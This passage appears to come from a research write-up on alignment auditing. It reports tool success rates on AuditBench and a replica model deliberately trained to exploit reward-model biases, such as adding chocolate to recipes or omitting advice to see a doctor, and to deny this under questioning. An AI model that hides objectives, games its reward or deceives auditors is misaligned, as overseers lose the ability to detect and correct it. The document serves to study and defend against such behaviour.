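| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
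| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many plain texts to continue | 58.0% |

Honesty steering did harm because it made models output false confessions, which the agent then investigated. Introspection adapters reached 59% on the same benchmark, only slightly higher than the best tool in the table.

The AuditBench averages combine very different results across models. Continuing plain text exposed more than 80% of the behaviours learned from documents. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and most did worse. The replica learned from both documents and example answers, and continuing plain text failed on it, so a method's average on AuditBench is a poor guide to how well it would work on the replica.

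Chat alone was enough to reliably find flattery, because flattery appears in ordinary answers. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models with planted biases in clinical reasoning. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, the more often an auditor found it from the model's outputs (correlation 0.79).

### What a prompt search would miss

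A search like ARES would be unlikely to find the replica's objective. Its filter would discard a request for a recipe, and its judge would have no reason to flag chocolate in the answer. A search that scored confessions would do no better, since the failed red teaming used the same method.

An answer can also do harm without looking harmful. One of the biases discourages advice to see a doctor, and the replica's test questions for it describe medical emergencies. An answer that suggests only home remedies might sound polite and sensible, but someone could die because it left out that advice.

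A tester who already knows a bias can easily expose it. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude write questions where following the bias would look out of place, such as a request for a salad dressing. It is harder to know what to ask when the bias is unknown. A better search could send ordinary requests to both the policy and the model it was trained from, then look for whatever has become more common. If chocolate appeared in 4 of 100 savoury recipes before training and in 40 afterwards, the tester could find the bias without the model admitting it.

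Testing the reward signal directly also avoids relying on the model, which may deny exploiting it. In the replica's training, adding chocolate to a recipe raised the score, and comparing answers that differed only in the chocolate would have shown this immediately. The comparison would not have revealed the model's wider aim of exploiting reward-model biases, though, because a model with that aim can also act on false beliefs about what its reward model scores highly.

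### A purpose-built case

Anthropic and the replication team deliberately put the beliefs, the exploitation and the denials into these models. The game therefore shows that a model can combine all three, but not how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may differ from those of real models.

The artificial set-up could make the audit easier or harder than a real one. Documents that list the biases leave traces that can be found with Diff Mining or by searching the training data, and the AuditBench paper notes that behaviours from narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. But the audit could also be harder because the model was trained specifically to withstand interrogation about its reward, which few developers would do.

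Each part of this setup could still arise unintentionally. The plain-language searches found biases in real reward models, and the papers describing those biases are public, so later models may well be trained on them. A reward model that gave lower scores to answers that admit faults would also discourage confessions. With little effort, developers could start to check whether these conditions occur together in practice by running Diff Mining on their own policies from before and after RLHF.
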